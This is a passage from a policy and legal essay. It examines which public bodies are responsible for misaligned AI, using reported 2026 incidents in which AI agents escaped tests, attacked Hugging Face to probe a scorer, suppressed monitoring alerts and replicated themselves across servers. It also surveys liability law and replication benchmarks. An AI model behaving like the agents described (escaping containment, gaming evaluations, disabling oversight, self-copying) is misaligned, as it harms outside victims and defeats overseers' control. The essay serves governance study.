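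If many bodies each claim part of the responsibility, a new agency could become one more claimant. It would help more to name a lead agency, or to create a council responsible for the whole, as Congress did for finance. Biber suggests using one agency to check another. In the weaker form, an agency can comment on another's decisions. In the stronger form, it can block them, much as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Both forms work only if some agency is already making the decisions. A coordinating council would have the same problem if none of its members had the power to stop a dangerous AI system.

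Sometimes no agency claims a risk, and sometimes many agencies each claim part of it. Which problem applies can differ from one duty to another. Several bodies might study misalignment while none has the authority to respond to it. Better coordination would then improve the studies but not the response. An incident would help to tell the two problems apart. The company or the victim may struggle to find any agency that will take the case if nobody claims the risk. When many agencies claim part of it, several may open inquiries while each assumes that another will order the system shut down.

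## Who took charge when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems without being told to. These incidents test the argument that no government body is responsible for misalignment, because anyone can check which public bodies responded, how soon, and with what powers.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of these break-ins. In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which was written for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*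 (2026), OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data and some of Hugging Face's credentials.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have.

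There may be many more cases. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, alleged in November that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The company reported these cases itself, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, citing NBC News, reported in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* that OpenAI had made 27 cases public. None of these incidents caused a known loss large enough to rank it above a Deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale.

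### Who noticed, and whom they told

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and cut off the agents' access on July 13 (the date given on Dubach's blog). It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published a notice on July 16, without yet knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI says it discovered the problem itself on July 19, when a security alert flagged unusual activity in its systems. Its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, alerted that company, and went public on July 21. But Bonta's lawyers write in their *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later. The state and the company still gave different accounts four months after the attack, and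 the difference bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank IAPS made this the first question that Congress should ask.

OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents getting internet access they were not supposed to have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed. A public body warned in May would have had about six weeks to act, though its officials might not have understood the warning either.

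The police first heard of the case as a crime by an unknown attacker. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI knew, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI then came forward, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment on July 23. The bureau may have kept investigating in private, but nothing public seems to have come of it. Once the case no longer looked like misuse, there was no obvious second agency to take it over.

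### The official response

Public bodies acted in roughly this order:

- In the days after July 21, the White House was monitoring the incident, as Fox Business reported in *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.
- In August, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, as Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Detrow and Myrow report that states also told the company to preserve its records.
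- On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), Steve Marshall, whose state had signed the coalition's letter, announced a subpoena to OpenAI.
- By September 6, Bonta had opened an investigation in California, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report.
- On September 9, members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Senator Josh Hawley asked 16 questions and wanted answers by October 1, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.
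- On September 30, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating AI companies across the industry.
- On October 1, Bonta revealed that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports.
- By October, Bonta and more than 20 other state attorneys general had called on Congress to regulate large AI models urgently, according to ITWeb.
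- On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI.

Alabama issued its subpoena six weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and California filed its lawsuit 18 weeks after. That is not slow for a lawsuit, but a body responsible for containing an agent that was still spreading would need to act much faster.

It is unclear whether the FTC opened its investigation in response to the Hugging Face attack. Detrow and Myrow describe the investigation as following the attack, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. If Axios is right, the FTC was alert enough to be looking at the industry already, but its investigation is poor evidence of a response to this incident.

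Everyone on the list who used a legal power used one that lawmakers had written for something else. California's suit relies on its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both decades older than AI agents. Bonta also had unusual leverage over OpenAI because, in return for his clearing its corporate restructuring in 2025, the company had signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, told a panel that the commission's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could apply to companies using AI. The senators sent letters, which do not by themselves compel a reply.

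Nobody on the list could have told OpenAI to stop testing that week. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a court could make OpenAI monitor its agents better, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Two bills in Congress, described in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, would let federal officials pause or shut down a dangerous model directly. In the meantime, OpenAI itself took the strongest measures, quarantining the model that had driven the attack and pausing some of its training.

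Two federal bodies that work on closely related problems seem to have had no public part in the response. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) had described CISA as short of resources and diminished in its role, so CISA may have been absent more because it was weak than because it thought someone else was responsible.

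Most of the attention fell on OpenAI. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that California had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. But a few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court to halt further AI development by Anthropic, Google and SpaceX as well as OpenAI, according to the Russian trade site Sostav in *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. In the Californian case, Bonta cites the break-in in Australia as a further example of what OpenAI's testing led to.

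### What investigators could see

Much of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from two reports published on August 26, one by OpenAI and one by the METR and Redwood team (Wijk and colleagues). The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave the team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, and supplied more data when the team pointed out gaps.

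OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation. It limited the scope to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The company's internal investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they flagged any important removals. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

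Wijk and colleagues worked by invitation and, unlike federal crash investigators, could not demand data. METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

Officials with subpoenas may not have gotten much more information. Bonta's lawyers say in their complaint that OpenAI gave them "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages, according to a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. No court has yet tested either claim.

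### Misaligned agents or a badly secured test?

If the attack was a security lapse, we can learn little from it about who is responsible for the risk of misaligned AI. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, raised this objection within days. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). OpenAI had told its agents to find complex ways of attacking software, loosened their restraints, and put them in an environment that failed to contain them.

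In his complaint, Bonta similarly dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Each side has a reason to prefer its own description, because a court can judge a company's decisions more easily than a model's goals, and a company looks less careless if the cause is a scientific problem that all its rivals share.

OpenAI's findings partly support the objection. In a test it built afterwards, running the models with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on the original tests.

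The agents tried to get out partly because some of their tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them.

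This belief led the agents to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to do this mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts said they were stealing an answer key. OpenAI had never built that check into its version of the test, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

Some of the agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others refused to take part. At least some of the agents were misaligned by Google DeepMind's test, which is whether they knew that their developer would object. The evidence is limited because the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of them.

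The training history is harder to explain as a security lapse. OpenAI found that complex cheating, including probing the limits of the systems around the model, increased during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. Better containment would have kept this tendency from doing harm outside, but would not have removed it. OpenAI concluded that alignment failed as much as security did, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

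If the break-ins are treated as a security failure rather than as misalignment, cybersecurity agencies would be natural candidates for responsibility, and the break-ins would do little to test the premise that misalignment fits no existing body's mission. Even so, no cybersecurity agency is known to have been inspecting OpenAI's test environment either.

### The record against the five duties

Public bodies did more on assessment than on any of an owner's other four duties, but they did almost all of it after the event. Investigators in Alabama, California and Washington asked good questions about what had gone wrong in July, though none of them is known to have been asking questions in May.

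The White House got the major AI companies to sign an agreement on developing AI responsibly, but NPR notes that it is nonbinding. European law may not cover the model OpenAI blames, which was for internal use only, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Companies handled the monitoring and the immediate response. Hugging Face found and removed the intruding agents, and OpenAI stopped the tests a week later. This worked partly because Hugging Face is a technology company with a capable security team, whereas a county hospital might have taken longer to notice the intrusion.

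No government official has had to answer for the result the way the Federal Aviation Administration's leaders did after the 737 MAX crashes. Hawley sent his questions to Sam Altman. No agency head had approved OpenAI's tests, so there was no official whose judgement Hawley could question.

Someone who doubts the orphan argument can fairly point out that many government bodies took an interest. Three months after the attack, at least 15 states, the FTC and a group of senators had shown some interest, and one state later sued. They did not all wait for someone else to act, as they might in the volunteer's dilemma. The doubter could add that this was the first incident of its kind, and that governments often discover they need a power when they find they lack it.

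But the attorneys general who came forward offered to investigate and punish, which they already do and which can bring them political credit. None offered to inspect laboratories or halt a dangerous test, and none clearly had the power to. This suggests that several public bodies share responsibility for investigating an incident afterwards, but none is responsible for preventing or stopping one.

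This judgement would be weaker if officials began to find problems before the companies reported them, but that had not obviously happened by November. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta used this against OpenAI in his lawsuit, but he was citing the company's own disclosure.

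## What prosecutors, consumer regulators and courts can reach

The attorneys general who pursued OpenAI relied on laws older than AI agents. The second premise of the orphan argument is that misalignment fits the mission of no existing body. That premise is false if laws like these deal with misaligned AI well enough. A misaligned agent's actions could lead to cases for prosecutors, consumer regulators and civil courts.

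### Crimes that nobody intended

Breaking into a computer is a federal crime in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As with most crimes, prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Most ordinary criminal statutes require that the accused acted "knowingly". According to a guide on the legal site Just Security, this means being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even without knowing it was illegal.

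An AI agent can carry out the act involved in a crime, but nobody can prosecute it because it is not a legal person. The guilty mind that the crime requires has to belong to a person or a company. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that it should not do something and then did it, but a prosecutor still could not charge the agent.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, considers three situations. If a user tells an agent to break in, the agent is a tool and the user is guilty. If a user gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court would have to decide whether a break-in was foreseeable enough to make the user a knowing participant. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated, criminal intent is much harder to prove. When the firm wrote, no court had decided a criminal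 case about an agent that hacked on its own.

So criminal law works well for misuse and badly for misalignment, as the orphan argument predicts, but prosecutors have some ways to narrow the gap.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might be liable under this provision if it switched off a capable model's safeguards and left it connected to outside networks. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

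The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program had spread through university and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a court let a claim proceed over a software update that had damaged a car. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's machines, and Porsche meant to send its update, though neither intended the damage. OpenAI's staff, as far as anyone knows, wanted their agents to stay inside the test. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asks in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) how the attack differs from the Morris worm, and the answer is probably this difference in intent.

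Prosecutors could also try to prove wilful blindness, which lets a court treat people as knowing something if they deliberately avoided finding out. This requires more than carelessness. An executive who told staff to stop reading the agents' logs might be wilfully blind, but one who read a warning and misunderstood it would not be.

Corporate criminal liability is of limited help. American courts hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work, at least partly for its benefit, but an AI agent is not an employee, so an employee must have committed the crime. Some courts have let juries combine what different employees knew, which could matter when one team has seen agents escape and another approves the next test. But combining employees' knowledge does not establish an intention to break into anything.

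British law has a similar gap. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should be a crime. The obstacle seems to be the wording of the statute more than the purpose of the police, who could investigate such an offence without changing their mission much if Parliament created it.

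The next company to lose control of an AI agent may be easier to prosecute, because it will have a harder time arguing that the event was unforeseeable. An executive order of June 2026 told the US attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but it created no new offence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can be a defence against a charge of recklessness.

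None of this would help with an agent that misbehaved only on its developer's machines. An agent that switched off the developer's monitoring might be extremely dangerous, but it would not have broken into anyone else's computer.

### Consumers, false promises and products

Consumer law depends less on intent. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and most state attorneys general have similar powers. What an official has to show depends on the claim:

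| Claim | What it needs | Could it cover training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A misleading statement that matters to consumers | Yes, if the company made claims about its internal work |
| Unfairness, under the FTC's statute | Actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, which they cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits do not outweigh | Possibly, if the danger extends to consumers outside |
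| Public nuisance, in California | Harm to a community or a considerable number of people | Possibly, but no court has ruled on it |
| Product liability | A product, a defect or inadequate warning, and an injury | Rarely, because the company has not supplied a product |

The FTC can act earlier than a private victim can. Sharma and Rozenshtein's *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (2024) points out that a private plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, whereas an agency can act on a potential or systemic risk. An agency can also demand confidential internal documents. But the actual or potential injury must be to consumers. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to protect their customers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes. It could argue that failing to contain an AI agent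 that steals other people's data is similar. A case about an agent that sabotaged its developer's research would fit those powers much less naturally.

Deception law can apply to what happens inside a laboratory because companies make public claims about their work there. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state would have had less basis for a deception claim against a developer that had promised nothing, so the law might encourage companies to keep quiet. California's Senate Bill 53 limits how much they can withhold by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans.

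Public nuisance is the broadest of these claims, since it requires neither a customer nor a false statement. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the case gets that far, a judge may have to decide how safe AI development should be. But in 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. California might do better, because its complaint is mainly about dangerous conduct, while the Oklahoma case was about selling a product.

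In the Californian case, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably do more for safety than the basic penalty. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court could count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misled customers, and it could also take away profits.

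Product law fits released systems better. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over harm to users, and The Decoder reports that the suit treats ChatGPT as a defective product. A similar claim over the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack would be hard to bring, because the prototype was never on sale. Federal product-safety officials, who can seek recalls of dangerous consumer goods, have the same problem with a model that consumers never received.

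### Suing over an agent that got out

At a panel in October, Aaron Rieke, the former FTC official, said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Keith reports that a negligence claim against a company would generally require a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury.

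Suppose a developer is training an agent to write faster software. The agent finds that it scores better with more computing power, escapes through a badly configured connection and takes over a hospital's servers. The hospital can't use its appointment system for two days and loses $3 million.

The hospital would first have to show that the developer owed it a duty, although the two had no dealings. A duty is easier to show if the agent corrupted files or equipment, because many American courts do not let strangers recover purely financial losses for negligence. To prove a breach, the hospital could compare the developer's precautions with accepted practice. Sharma and Rozenshtein note that courts often cite standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as evidence of reasonable care, so voluntary standards can have some legal force. The $3 million would count as an injury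 if the court accepts that type of loss. To prove causation, the hospital would need to show that better containment would probably have kept the agent out and that the harm was foreseeable.

According to Alston & Bird, a recent California law generally prevents a company from escaping liability solely because its AI acted autonomously. The hospital would still have to prove the rest of its case, mostly from logs that belong to the developer.

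The hospital would also have to know that the agent had been there. Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models breached had not noticed. An agent that copied itself to the hospital's servers and stayed there without disrupting anything might cause almost no measurable loss. This could be more alarming for safety than the two-day outage, but the hospital would have little to sue for.

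### Making developers carry the risk

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) argue in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that society should rely more on liability for catastrophes and less on direct safety regulation. They designed a liability scheme for deepwater drilling after the 2010 BP oil spill. The firm in charge of a dangerous activity would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for all the damage even if nobody had been careless. It would have to prove that it had enough money or insurance to cover most disasters, and pay a tax on the expected losses beyond that.

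Viscusi and Zeckhauser reason that a company knows more about its own operations than a regulator does and can pay specialists more than the government can. They add that regulators are open to political pressure and capture by industry. They would keep safety inspections but have the regulator focus mainly on setting financial requirements and the tax. They also want one firm to be responsible from the start. Under their scheme, BP would have owed victims all the compensation and recovered what it could from its many contractors by private agreement.

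Imagine an AI developer with $50 billion in assets and insurance, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the company's own expected payment is only $50 million, because it cannot pay more than it has. The tax covers the difference:

0.001 × ($200 billion − $50 billion) = $150 million a year.

Suppose better containment would halve the risk and cost $80 million a year. Without the tax, containment would save the company $25 million in expected payments, so the company wouldn't buy it. With the tax, containment would also save $75 million in tax, for a total of $100 million, and would be worth buying.

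The tax works only if it falls when the company becomes safer, so somebody has to measure the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest inviting insurers or rival firms to bid to cover 5% of any damage beyond the company's resources. The government would multiply the lowest bid by 20 to set the tax. In the example, a bidder who wanted only to break even would ask for $7.5 million, which gives the correct tax of $150 million.

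Parts of the scheme would work badly for AI. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest the cost of the worst accident so far as a convenient starting point for the financial requirement. For drilling, that was the $20 billion BP fund. Known accidents with misaligned agents have cost far less, so this rule would set the requirement much too low. They also reject punitive damages because everyone notices a huge oil spill. That assumption is unsafe for AI, since two of Anthropic's three victims did not notice what had happened. The developer is clearly in charge during training, but responsibility is harder to assign once many people have modified an openly available model.

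Others want to copy the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to make nuclear power insurable. At the time Viscusi and Zeckhauser wrote, each reactor operator had to buy $375 million of private insurance, and a shared industry fund could pay up to about $13 billion more. *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a similar government-backed scheme for AI, with its own pricing model. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Experts on the October panel doubted that anyone could price the risk well, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses, so an insurer could face claims from many customers at once.

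Viscusi and Zeckhauser call the nuclear insurance requirement ridiculously low and say that contributing to a shared fund does not give a firm a reason to be safe. By contrast, a proposal published by Lawfare would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what one of them could pay, so that they would have a reason to monitor each other. That incentive is probably stronger with fewer companies, because five AI developers sharing a bill equally would each pay 20% of it, while a hundred reactors would each pay 1%. Five rivals might still find it difficult to inspect each other's secret models.

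### When nobody can pay, or nobody is left to sue

Wiener uses the term underdeterrence for the problem that damage can exceed what a company can pay or leave no court to hear the claim. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil, writing for the think tank LawAI, proposes that courts impose punitive damages in near-miss cases, where an AI system causes a small harm that the company can pay for but that is associated with a much larger harm it couldn't pay for.

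For instance, suppose that each year a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a related accident that costs $10 million. If courts added $10 billion to the damages for each such accident, the company would pay an average of $1 billion a year in added damages, equal to the expected loss from the disaster.

That award is a thousand times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times will be constitutional. Weil argues in another LawAI commentary that state courts have the power to make the change, but he admits that estimating a catastrophe that has not happened is a "formidable epistemic challenge". Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely. Weil acknowledges this in the discussion of *Tort Law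 Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the damages to depend on how closely the two risks are correlated. He also concedes that the method works poorly for catastrophes that give no warning.

The tax has an advantage in such cases because the company pays it before anything happens, so collecting it doesn't depend on anyone surviving. But the auction would fail for an extinction risk, since a bidder would never have to pay out and could bid almost nothing. Officials would have to set the tax from their own estimate of the danger, so the scheme would need a very capable regulator even though it was intended to rely less on regulators.

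### The duties these bodies can perform

Prosecutors, consumer regulators and courts are best at responding to harm. Judges can also forbid future conduct, sometimes within days. In September 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI said the suit had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). But a judge acts only when somebody brings a case, and in early July no outsider knew enough to bring one.

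Prosecutors, consumer regulators and courts can set some rules through court orders and settlements. Settlements are also their best chance of monitoring a developer. The FTC often requires a company that settles a data-security case to accept outside assessments for up to 20 years. Similar terms could bring assessors into an AI laboratory while it is training a model, but only if the FTC has already accused the company of breaking the law.

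These bodies can investigate particular companies, but nobody has told them to estimate how likely a loss of control is across the industry. They also aren't fully accountable for the result. Voters can remove an elected attorney general who handles a case badly, but they would have little reason to blame one for a disaster the office had no legal power to prevent.

The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that misalignment lies outside every existing mission. Consumer regulators and civil courts often deal with careless companies, and a misaligned agent can be evidence of carelessness. The premise is more plausible for a developer that took reasonable care, told the truth and still trained a dangerous system that has not yet hurt anybody. That company may have committed no offence and broken no promise, so prosecutors and courts may have nothing to act on until the system escapes.

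## Cybersecurity agencies as owners of rogue or self-replicating agents

If a misaligned AI system escaped, its developer or victim would probably contact the government agencies that have dealt with hackers for years, because an agent running on computers without authorization looks much like an intruder.

In the United States, the main cybersecurity agency is CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security. Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The European Union has ENISA, which supports the member states' own cybersecurity bodies.

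### The case for the agencies

CISA and the NCSC help victims of computer break-ins, pass warnings between companies and countries, and have contacts at the large technology firms. A new AI agency would need years to build those contacts. Staff at CISA and the NCSC are also used to acting before they know who is behind an attack, as they would have to with a runaway agent.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test 122 times on seven frontier models and gave the agents internet access. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the test, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In the worst case, an agent used several fake identities to win over the maintainer of a real open-source project. It tried to add malicious code to the project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

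AISI's security team detected the incident with ordinary methods for catching hackers. The agent's use of Tor, a tool that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off an alert, and the team found unusual amounts of data leaving AISI's systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The NCSC then helped AISI repair its defences. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its testing by October.

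### The joint guidance on agentic AI

It matters whether these agencies consider unintended goals their responsibility. CISA (2026) released guidance on AI agents on May 1 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ENISA was not a co-author.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies list "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" as a risk, so they don't treat unintended goals only as a matter of permissions and access. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or behave differently during a test.

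The agencies still write mostly about attackers. Three of their five example scenarios depend on one, including the scenario for behaviour risks, in which a malicious insider gets an agent to delete firewall logs. They use the heading "rogue agents" for agents that somebody has compromised, which is nearly the opposite of what people worried about misalignment mean by the phrase.

Most of the remedies limit what an agent can access. Operators should give it as few permissions as possible, isolate it, log what it does and require human approval for drastic actions. These measures would also help against a misaligned agent, because it couldn't delete a database without access to it.

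A few remedies deal with goals directly. One is for developers to test for specification gaming, or technically achieving an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Another is for operators to monitor for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with the ones they approved. This comparison could catch an agent that had rewritten its own task list, but it would probably miss the agent that learned to run to the coin's old position, because that agent's stated objective would still have been to collect the coin.

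The agencies recommend handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks instead of as a separate discipline. This is closer to claiming the subject than to refusing it, as the FBI in Wilson's account refused narcotics. But they leave the work to the organisations that build and use agents, which they say should define "risk ownership" in their own policies. They don't name a public body that owns the risk or discuss who may order a server shut down.

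Australia's national cybersecurity agency applied the guidance to a real case in August. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. A day later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described this as an example of goal misalignment. The agency treated the case as part of its subject even though no criminal was involved, which counts against the premise that misalignment fits no existing body's mission. It responded with advice, such as keeping agents to low-risk tasks and having a person review their actions.

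### Whether an agent could copy itself

A cybersecurity agency would have the most to do if agents could spread from machine to machine. AISI's *RepliBench* is a set of tests for autonomous replication, which AISI defines as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. The tests cover four steps:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
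- getting hold of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned
- installing a copy on another computer
- keeping the copy running for a long time

*RepliBench* consists of 86 tasks in 20 families. The first five frontier models tested on it could start up rented servers and extract model weights protected by simple security, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that financial services require and setting up copies that would last.

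Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later steps.

AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete the steps in sequence, undetected. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). AISI adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told to.

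AISI had posted no newer replication scores on its blog by late October 2026, but others had tested something similar. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research had agents break into other computers and set up working copies of Qwen, an openly available model. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A year earlier the success rate had been 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The copies made further copies in only 9% of runs at the second step of the chain and 6% at the third. In one run an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India.

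The 81% is for Opus copying a model that anyone can download, so the experiment did not test whether it could steal its own closely guarded weights. Palisade had also deliberately made the target computers vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports.

The second qualification is less reassuring after a test that AISI published in December. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built an imitation company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of its research systems in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

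The test did not measure replication, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

### A copy on rented servers in four countries

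Suppose a Californian developer lets an AI agent manage its computing accounts. The agent copies its weights and software to rented servers in Virginia, London, Helsinki and Mumbai, and the copies keep running after staff switch off the original. The agent paid for the servers through the developer's accounts, so it has not broken into anything yet.

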